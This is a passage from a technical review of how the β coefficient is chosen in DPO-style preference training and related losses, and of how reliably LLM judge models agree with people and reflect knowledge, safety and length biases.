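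The mixture is exact for one-token answers but approximate for longer ones, because each step ignores the tokens that come later. Suppose the reference model answers "A" half the time, and otherwise writes "B" followed by "C" or "D" with equal probability. Training leaves the choice between A and B at 50–50, but makes C follow B 90% of the time. At λ = 2, the exact rule gives the answer BC a probability of 61%. Mixing token by token gives it 49%, because the two models agree on the first token and so the mixture leaves B at 50%. At λ = 0.5 the error is much smaller, with figures of 35% and 38%.

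The derivation also assumes that training reached the ideal model for its β. Real runs fall short of that, and changing β can affect them differently from the ideal model. In Kruzhilov's runs with plain SGD, lowering β below a certain point made the model move less, whereas raising λ always moves it further in the direction it has already gone.

### How closely mixing matched retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a T5-Large model trained by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. They tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to β values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained the model at each of those β values for comparison. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. Mixing and retraining gave similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both showed that a β below 0.1 would have been better.

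Mixing matched retraining less closely on another measure, the share of pairs in which a model assigned the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. The gap widened as λ grew. When the team trained the model with DPO instead, the mixing results favoured a β above 0.1, the opposite direction from before, so the best β depended on the training method even on the same task.

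A more practical test used Zephyr 7B, a public chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Its MT-Bench score was near its highest at λ = 1 and only slightly lower at λ = 0.5. Since a higher β might protect abilities that DPO tends to damage, Liu and colleagues retrained the model at β = 0.2.

| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before DPO | not given | 36.5% |
| DPO at β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7% |
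| DPO at β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0% |

Doubling β from 0.1 recovered most of the lost ability in school mathematics with almost no loss of chat quality. Anyone choosing β by MT-Bench score alone would have kept 0.1. The result comes from one retrained model, but a gap of 17 points on GSM8K is too large for the choice of test questions to explain.

Large values of λ can degrade the text. In one example, a PaLM 2 model had to restate arguments about student debt without adding any of its own. It invented material at λ = 0.011 and did the task properly at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

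### What mixing costs

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate answers, which is a drawback in a released product, but mixing can still help narrow a sweep. For the 4-billion-parameter model in the sweep by Mahadik and colleagues, each setting took about 100 GPU-hours to train and 40 to evaluate. Mixing would remove the training and at most double the evaluation, so each extra value of β would take up to 80 GPU-hours instead of 140. A developer who wants a single model at the end must still retrain at the chosen value.

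Averaging the two models' weights, instead of their logits, produces one model that runs at normal speed. Liu and colleagues found that this worked on Zephyr, but gave lower MT-Bench scores than mixing logits. Either way, the developer still has to choose λ, using the same scores they would otherwise use to choose β. Neither method removes the need to search over learning rates, which seemed to matter more than β in the Qwen3 sweep.

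### SimPO's two coefficients

SimPO, which appeared earlier as a rival to ε-DPO, drops the reference model. Write a(y) for an answer's average log-probability per token under the model in training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use

loss = −log σ(β × a(chosen) − β × a(rejected) − γ),

where γ is a target margin. Their motive was a mismatch between DPO's loss and the way models generate text. DPO rewards a change relative to the reference model, so it can succeed on a pair while the rejected answer remains the more likely one. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

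The two coefficients interact because the expression inside σ reaches zero when the gap between the two averages equals γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, that gap is 0.5, so the tokens of the chosen answer are typically about 1.65 times as probable as those of the rejected one. Raising β to 10 without changing γ cuts the target gap to 0.1.

The loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of language models to keep what they already know. They found that the KL divergence stayed low in practice. The learning rate therefore does part of what β does in DPO, and the developer has to set it along with β and γ. They recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

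SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench the two were almost level.

### ξ-DPO's diagnosis and replacement

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ξ-DPO* that SimPO's β is hard to tune because it affects which pairs the model learns from. Without γ, SimPO's gradient has the same form as DPO's, except that the margin is replaced by d, the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. Raising β from 5 to 10 cuts the gradient's weight from 0.38 to 0.07 for a correctly ordered pair with d = 0.5, but raises it from 4.6 to 9.9 for a wrongly ordered pair with d = −0.5. Changing β therefore has quite different effects on a dataset with many wrongly ordered pairs and one with many easy pairs, and the developer can't adjust the weight of one group without affecting the other.

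Their evidence on γ is less convincing. They trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on the two kinds of data from the β-DPO experiments. On low-gap data, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On high-gap data, the same change lowered it only from 31.5% to 30.2%. Fan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data, but they used β = 2 for the low-gap runs and β = 10 for the high-gap ones. The target gap γ/β therefore fell from 3 to 0.5 on low-gap data and from 0.6 to 0.1 on high-gap data. To meet a target of 3, chosen tokens must typically be 20 times as probable as rejected ones, and training towards that could severely damage a model on either dataset.

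ξ-DPO replaces the gap with a relative gap,

m = (a(chosen) − a(rejected)) / |a(chosen) + a(rejected)|,

which lies between −1 and 1. Any β would multiply the top and bottom equally, so it cancels. The loss is the square of ξ − m while m is below the target ξ, and close to zero once m has passed it. For averages of −0.8 and −1.0, m is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. With ξ = 0.35, the loss is (0.35 − 0.11)², or about 0.06.

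The developer finds ξ by computing m for every pair with the starting model and taking a percentile of the values, so no trial runs are needed. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data. They classify a dataset by the strength of the reward model that labelled it, reasoning that only a strong reward model can rank answers of similar quality.

ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO's in four set-ups. Each of these gaps is within the sampling error for independent results. ξ-DPO got 69.0% right and SimPO 68.7% on writing database queries, a task with checkable answers.

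Small changes to the percentile hardly mattered, but misclassifying the data as high-gap or low-gap did. On the low-gap Llama 3 data, using the 99.9th percentile instead of the 95th cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. A developer could not have seen this risk from the measured gaps. Two datasets for the same Llama 3 model, one classed as high-gap and the other as low-gap, had 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35. Their values of ξ were 0.90 and 0.35, almost entirely because of the label. The method replaces a search over two coefficients with this binary choice, but the learning rate must still be chosen, and the team used a different one for each model family.

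### SimPER, a loss with no coefficient

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, go further and use

loss = −exp(a(chosen)) + exp(a(rejected)).

Each exponential is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. This equals the inverse of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0, the geometric means are 0.45 and 0.37, and the loss is −0.08. This loss has no β, whereas Kruzhilov's centred-softplus loss keeps β but changes its role.

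The loss pushes less against a rejected answer as that answer becomes less likely, because the gradient with respect to each average is the geometric mean itself. In Xiao and colleagues' runs, SimPER lowered the probability of chosen answers less than SimPO did. They suggest that this helps with mathematics, where the chosen answer is often the correct one. On GSM8K, a Llama 3 base model scored 51.0% after SimPER, 38.7% after DPO and 31.5% after SimPO.

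The loss is "hyperparameter-free", but training with it still requires choosing hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Xiao and colleagues searched four learning rates for every method, including their own. Without β or a reference model, the learning rate and the length of training are the main controls on how far the model moves from its starting point.

Fan and colleagues reran SimPER at a single learning rate and got a much worse result. The table shows length-controlled win rates for instruction-tuned Mistral 7B in the two sets of experiments.

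| Method | SimPER experiments | ξ-DPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1% | 19.0% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 20.3% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| SimPER | 37.8% | 24.3% |
| ξ-DPO | not tested | 33.2% |

SimPER ranked first in the paper by Xiao and colleagues that introduced it, but well behind SimPO in a rival paper by Fan and colleagues. Fan and colleagues attribute this to SimPER's lack of a target margin, but the learning rate is another possible cause, since they did not tune it for SimPER. Their rate was one of the four that Xiao and colleagues had searched, so it was not an unreasonable choice, and a developer who took SimPER's claim of "no tuning" literally could easily have made it.

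### Comparisons after equal tuning

New losses, like the per-pair methods, are usually compared with baselines that were tuned over a narrower range of settings. Xiao and colleagues, who followed SimPO's search strategy, list 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tuned eight losses more evenly. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, generally with several learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days on Nvidia A100 chips.

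DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the scores of the two answers. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise losses, which also push each answer's score towards its own target level. The table shows each loss at its best setting. The first two columns give win rates, and the last two give average accuracy on six mathematics tests that need no judge model.

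| Loss | Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
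| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

SimPO showed little of its reported advantage over DPO. It led by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, a third of the largest gain Meng and colleagues reported, and each score has a 95% interval of nearly ±2 points. It led by 0.4 points on summaries, and DPO led by 1.3 points in mathematics at both sizes. The Arena-Hard result may be slightly unfair to SimPO, because it was tried with seven settings on that model and DPO with 18.

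The pairwise losses did keep their advantage on the 8B model, where each of the four scored higher on Arena-Hard than all four pointwise losses, by about five points on average. The same gap appeared with Mistral 7B and in mathematics at 14 billion parameters, but not clearly in the smaller models. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on raising or lowering both answers' scores together. In their simulation with very small networks, the gap appeared when the task was neither too hard nor too easy for the network.

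Some of the DPO baselines in earlier papers were probably too weak because the searches didn't try low enough values of β. On UltraFeedback, Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best β for DPO was 0.01 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.005 for Mistral 7B and 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B. The usual grid of 0.01 to 0.1 misses the last two. Mahadik and colleagues found a higher value, 0.04, on the same dataset, but they used a learning rate at least four times higher. A low learning rate already limits how far the model moves from its starting point, so it may need less restraint from β.

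SimPO's β was no easier to choose in advance than DPO's. Across the study's six set-ups, the best value for SimPO ranged from 0.5 to 20, a factor of 40, and the best for DPO from 0.003 to 0.1, a factor of 33. In mathematics, the best SimPO value was 20, the highest tested and at least eight times what Meng and colleagues recommended.

Adding β can also improve losses designed without it, such as ORPO and ASFT. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added such a coefficient to both and tuned it, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 3.5 points with ORPO and 8.3 with ASFT. On Reddit summaries, ASFT gained 43 points. They did not test SimPER or ξ-DPO, but SimPER in effect fixes a similar coefficient at 1, so it might gain from tuning too.

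Better preference labels can raise a model's win rate more than a better loss does. In Fan and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.2% after DPO on one set of pairs, and 51.9% after DPO on a set built with a stronger reward model. Switching from DPO to SimPO added less than four points on either set.

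## How far judge scores agree with people and with tests of knowledge and safety

Most of the gains reported for new losses and adjusted values of β are in scores from judge models. How much those scores mean depends on whether the judge agrees with people about single pairs of answers, whether a benchmark using that judge ranks models as people would, and whether either kind of agreement tracks accuracy and safety. Good results on one of these don't guarantee the others.

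### Agreement with people on single pairs

The best-known figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to MT-Bench questions. On the first turn of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Both figures leave out ties, which removes about a third of the votes. GPT-4's ties include pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

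GPT-4's higher figure doesn't show that it judged better than a person. Suppose on every question 89% of people prefer the same answer. Two people then agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), because sometimes only one of them is in the minority. A judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a person 89% of the time.

Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% when their win rates were similar to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Neighbouring values of β usually produce similar models, so 70% is the more relevant figure for a sweep. If a judge misjudges 30% of wins and 30% of losses, a true win rate of 55% appears as 52%. Detecting that smaller lead takes about six times as many prompts.

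Better judge models have hardly changed the rate of agreement with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the strongest models of April 2026, on 2,391 human comparisons from MT-Bench. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time.

They also report Cohen's kappa values of 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between the agreement rates and kappa, because 85% agreement on an evenly split choice between two answers gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the agreement rates exclude.

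### Why people disagree

If people agree with each other only 81% of the time, no judge can get close to 100% agreement with individual voters. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at where such disagreements come from by asking raters which of two answers was better overall and, separately, which had more of a particular attribute, such as humour or detail.

Seven people rated 23 pairs of answers, 21 of which the researchers had picked because judge models disagreed about them. Any two people agreed on which answer was better 62% of the time, but on which showed more of an attribute, such as humour or empathy, 92% of the time. In one example, a user says that all their lamps were stolen in the night and asks how they must have felt. One answer makes a pun on "de-lighted" and the other offers sympathy. All seven people found the pun funnier and the sympathetic answer more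 empathetic. Four preferred the sympathetic answer, two preferred the pun and one gave no verdict. Of 21 judge models, 13 preferred the pun.

Neither choice is a mistake, so counting one as a judge error would be misleading. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern among the judges on 50,013 pairs, where they agreed 74% of the time overall and 88% of the time on attributes. Some disagreement is more than a matter of taste, though. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 86% for attributes in general.

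Developers can adjust a judge's priorities without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute ratings and learned new weights for them from labelled pairs, which raised average agreement with the labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer who values accuracy over warmth could use such weights to make that priority explicit.

### Pairs in which one answer is wrong

JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, so the right choice doesn't depend on taste. The pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Norman and colleagues also ran their judges on these pairs, and judges with almost equal scores on MT-Bench scored very differently.

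| Judge | Agreement with human votes, MT-Bench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

Agreement with MT-Bench votes is therefore a poor way to choose a judge for questions with right answers. The table also gives reason to doubt older DPO results, because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a 2023 version of GPT-4 as their standard judge, and even the later GPT-4o was right on only two-thirds of the JudgeBench pairs. Those pairs are deliberately difficult, so the error rate on ordinary chat prompts should be lower.

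A stricter count gives credit only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Using this count, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports JudgeBench scores of 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% for GPT-4o and 36% for GPT-4o-mini.

They also built pairs of explanations that differed by one planted error, such as an invented fact, a reversed inference, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. On 139 hard pairs, constructed without reference to the judges' past mistakes, accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Missing qualifications were especially hard to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the complete explanation in only 37% of those pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best judge reached 57%. There were only 30 such pairs, and language models wrote them, so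 some of the omissions may not have mattered much. The result is still a reason for caution when using a judge to compare medical or legal answers, where a missing caveat can be serious.

Averages can hide this kind of weakness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classifying answers as accurate or not were right 96% to 97% of the time overall but only 62% to 66% on ambiguous items. Longer instructions raised accuracy on those items by less than five points, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Long tasks are harder still for judges, as *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found by planting faults in the work of AI research agents. The best judges detected 46% of the faults in reasoning, 55% of those in tool use and 48% of those in the final report.

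Judges assess correctness much more accurately when a reference answer exists and they are given it. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt, but only 3 times when it first solved the problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar effect for newer, cheaper judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning. With a reference answer for each prompt, these judges matched reasoning judges on correctness.

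### Ranking models as people do

A judge that errs on single pairs can still rank models well, because errors may cancel over hundreds of prompts. Researchers usually test this with Spearman's correlation between a benchmark's ranking and the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. For n models without ties, it equals

1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

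Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared several benchmarks in this way and proposed a new one, AlignEval, which ranks models by how well they judge other models' answers. Each of its 2,671 items has an instruction, two answers and a stored verdict from GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model scores well if it reproduces those verdicts, and testing a new model needs no further judging by GPT-4o or Claude.

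The evidence for the idea is an experiment with 15 models, in which GPT-4o assessed both their answers and their judgements. On Arena-Hard prompts, the ranking of the models by their answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by their judgements. That figure excludes the half of the comparisons on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Including them lowered the correlation to 0.79.

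They then ranked 23 models and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking from April 2025, adjusted for style.

| Benchmark | Correlation with human ranking | After averaging ranks with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| AlignEval, Claude's verdicts | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's verdicts | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.75 | 0.93 |

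AlignEval did about as well as benchmarks that judge the models' own answers. But IFEval, which uses automatic checks instead of a judge, had the highest correlation of any single benchmark in the table.

AlignEval has an obvious weakness for DPO research. As Liu, Liu and Cohan point out, training a model to judge could raise its score without improving its answers. DPO might also change a model's answers without changing its ability to judge, which their experiments don't test. The scores can mislead even when comparing ordinary models. With GPT-4o's verdicts, Llama 3 8B scored 6 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 26, although human voters ranked Llama 3 8B slightly higher.

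### Why a high correlation may not help with β

The correlation for AlpacaEval 2 is much lower than the 0.95 that Xu and colleagues found for the same benchmark with 20 other models. The correlation depends on which models are ranked. Models that differ greatly are easy to put in order, so they can produce a high correlation even if the benchmark gets every close comparison wrong.

Suppose a developer trains five models of very different quality, each at two values of β. People rank the ten results from 1 to 10, and the two versions of each model are next to each other in the ranking. A benchmark puts the five models in the right order but always scores the worse version of each model higher, so its ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10 and 9. Every rank is off by one, so S, the sum of the squared differences, is 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. That correlation would look excellent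 in a paper, but a developer who used the benchmark to choose β would pick the worse value for all five models.

This effect is milder in real scores. In the comparison by Liu, Liu and Cohan, Arena-Hard's correlation with the human ranking falls from 0.91 across all the models to about 0.34 among the ten that people ranked highest. Even those ten come from several companies and vary widely in size, so they probably differ more than two runs of a sweep do.

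A correlation across β settings would be more informative. Mahadik and colleagues measured such correlations between chat benchmarks and found mostly good agreement, but judge models scored all of them. To validate a judge for comparing β settings, researchers would need human votes on models that differ only in β.

### SOS-Bench

A judge could match human preferences perfectly and still give higher scores to models that know less or behave less safely. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOS-Bench to check for this. The benchmark combines 19 existing tests that have known answers, with 152,380 items in total, and scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety separately.

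The three parts differ greatly in size. Safety has about 129,000 items, of which 58,500 come from BBQ, a test of social bias. World knowledge has about 22,600, including factual questions, mathematics and logic problems. Instruction following has only 740, so its scores are uncertain by about ±3.5 points. One of the safety tests, WMDP, covers knowledge useful for building weapons and gives credit for wrong answers, so a model can gain points by knowing less.

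Before using SOS-Bench, Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on four public benchmarks. HELM and LiveBench, which both rely mainly on known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard's judge scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. The human votes correlated more strongly with those two benchmarks, at 0.65 and 0.68. With only eight models, these figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. They suggest a weak relation, a more modest claim than the abstract's that judge preferences "do not correlate" with knowledge, safety and instruction following.

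Feuer and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO training on UltraFeedback.

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

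DPO multiplied the Arena-Hard score by 1.5 to 2.9. Knowledge scores fell by one to two points in all three models, and no change in instruction following was larger than the uncertainty. Safety scores rose by five points in the Magpie model and by less than one point in the other two.

Even those small safety gains are doubtful. In a second set of results for the UltraChat model, the safety score after DPO is 46.8 instead of 48.5, which turns a slight gain into a loss. The Arena-Hard score before DPO also differs, at 4.4 instead of 9.2, but it rises sharply after DPO in both sets.

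The models before DPO provide the clearest evidence against relying on one judge score. The Magpie model scored four times as high as the Tulu model on Arena-Hard, but did worse on knowledge, instruction following and safety.

Fine-tuning data also mattered more than DPO for most of these measures. Instruction following varied by 7.2 points across the three fine-tuned models and safety by 6.7, while DPO's average effects were 0.2 and 2.0 points. In a wider comparison of fine-tuning datasets, Feuer and colleagues found that size was the strongest predictor of scores on all three parts of SOS-Bench, but not on Arena-Hard. Instruction following gained most from larger datasets. Varied mixtures also tended to beat specialist data. Llama 3 Instruct averaged 13.8 on mathematics, compared with 3.3 for a model trained on 400,000 mathematics examples. The datasets differ in content and quality as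 well as size, so the comparison can't show that size alone caused the improvement.

### What other work confirms or disputes

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its judge score on MT-Bench from 2.7 to 6.0, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35 to 37. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 scores highly without adding much knowledge.

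Later DPO experiments support that conclusion. When Liu, Guo and colleagues retrained Zephyr with twice the β, its school mathematics score rose by 17 points while its MT-Bench score hardly changed. In the Qwen3 sweep, the best learning rate for chat was usually far from the best for tests with fixed answers.

The findings of SOS-Bench and of the comparison by Liu, Liu and Cohan can both be true, although they seem to conflict. IFEval's strong result in that comparison means that people tend to prefer models that follow checkable instructions. Across 23 models of very different ability, the stronger ones tend to do better at everything, so most scores rise together. DPO on a single model changes its style and some of its abilities by different amounts, so its scores may not rise together. Evidence from a single model is therefore more relevant to choosing β.

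Feuer and colleagues tested small models on only one judge-scored benchmark, and they caution against assuming that other judges would behave the same way. The best judges have since become much better at recognising correct answers on JudgeBench, so a modern judge might reward knowledge more than the 2023 version of GPT-4 did. But this improvement has not brought closer agreement with human votes, so it is unsafe to assume that a better judge's chat scores measure knowledge. Repeating the DPO experiment with a 2026 judge would show whether they do.

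### The case for using judges

Judge models measure how helpful a model is in conversation, which tests with fixed answers miss. LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, scored 47 on MMLU, ten points above the small fine-tuned model in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but only 2.6 on MT-Bench. When a user asked how central-bank bond purchases might affect daily life, it repeated the same phrase about the money supply.

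Judges are also cheap. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) estimated that 1,000 judgements cost about $12 with GPT-6 and $0.044 with JEV, a model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. At those prices, judging 18 runs of a sweep on 805 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, would cost about $350 with GPT-6 and $1.28 with JEV.

JEV, the cheaper judge, was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 overall, but it trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. When human reviewers examined 69 disputed JudgeBench items without knowing which judge had given which verdict, they agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. Li, Miao and colleagues also combined the two judges, accepting JEV's verdict when it was confident and passing the other 31% of pairs to GPT-6. This gave slightly higher accuracy than GPT-6 alone at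 41% of its cost. On long prose with no reference to check against, all the language-model judges they tested were confident but performed near chance.

Another advantage is repeatability, since a developer can run the same judge with the same prompt on every checkpoint. But repeatable verdicts can still be inaccurate. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave almost the same verdicts when a pair was repeated but strongly favoured the response in one position.

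Human raters are expensive and disagree with each other, so replacing the judge with a few volunteers would not necessarily give a better measure. Human labels are most useful for checking the judge on the models being evaluated, for example with the correction for judge errors that Lee and colleagues describe.

For a sweep over β, the evidence supports using a judge to discard clearly worse runs, but not to choose between close ones without human comparisons. When prompts have correct answers, giving the judge a reference answer or checking responses automatically is more reliable than using the judge alone. Knowledge and safety need separate tests before and after DPO, because the chat score can rise while either gets worse.

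## How judges react to length, style, order and authorship

A judge model's mistakes do the most harm in a sweep over β when they depend on something β changes. Length is the best-documented case, because DPO makes answers longer and many judges prefer longer answers. Researchers measure such biases by changing an answer's form, position or label while keeping its content as constant as possible.

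### How DPO lengthens answers

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues and on Reddit summaries, with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The preferred answers in the data were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones for dialogues and about 8% longer for summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and the answers became longer as β decreased.

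The models extended a weak tendency far beyond the data. On answers from the dataset, their implicit reward (β times the log-ratio) had little or no correlation with length. On answers the models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) adds that the DPO loss tends to be larger on pairs whose chosen answer is longer. Those pairs therefore have larger gradients and more influence on training.

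Park and colleagues' remedy adds a length penalty to the loss:

loss = −log σ(βΔ + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected)).

Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. The sum inside σ then starts at 1 instead of 0, so the pair's gradient starts at 0.27β instead of 0.5β. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the gradient starts at 0.73β, so the model learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

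With the penalty, models trained at a low β wrote answers as short as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were still close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries.

The penalty also changed how the win rate developed during training. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate did not. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes. In later experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, however, a length penalty did not stop win rates from falling at high divergence.

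### How much judges favour length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs, each consisting of an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. The padding added elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for padded answers | Preference for markdown |
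|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, each length score is uncertain by up to about ±0.28, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may have no length preference at all. In a second test, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they do favour longer answers when the extra length is useful.

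Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But natural pairs can differ in quality as well as length, so a judge that favours longer answers can show no correlation if those answers are often worse. Soumik's padded pairs are therefore the better test.

Another way to separate the two effects is to compare judges with human raters, as *PRIMEAPE* (2026) does in several languages. When judges picked a winner where people saw a tie, they picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers much more than people did, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them slightly less.

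### The length-controlled win rate

Changing the prompt to ask for longer or shorter answers shifted AlpacaEval's raw win rate substantially. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline, either for as much detail as possible or for concise answers. Against its ordinary answers, the detailed ones had a win rate of 64.3% and the concise ones 22.9%.

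To remove this effect, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(the model's answer wins) = σ(model term + length term + prompt term).

The model term measures how strong the model is overall compared with the baseline. The length term is φ × tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer has little effect. The prompt term reflects how hard each prompt is for the baseline and how much that matters for the model being scored. Dubois and colleagues estimated prompt difficulty from all the models on the leaderboard together, and the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model therefore leaves the existing scores unchanged.

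The length-controlled win rate is the average of the regression's predictions over the 805 prompts, with the length term set to zero.

Suppose a run with a small β has a raw win rate of 60%, all prompts are equally difficult, and the run's answer to a typical prompt is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. A 60% win rate is log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If φ is 0.4, length contributes 0.4 × tanh(1), or 0.305. Removing it leaves 0.100, which is a win rate of 52.5%. A second run, with a larger β, has a raw win rate of 55% and writes answers of the same length as the baseline's. Its win rate stays at 55%, so the adjustment reverses the order of the two runs.

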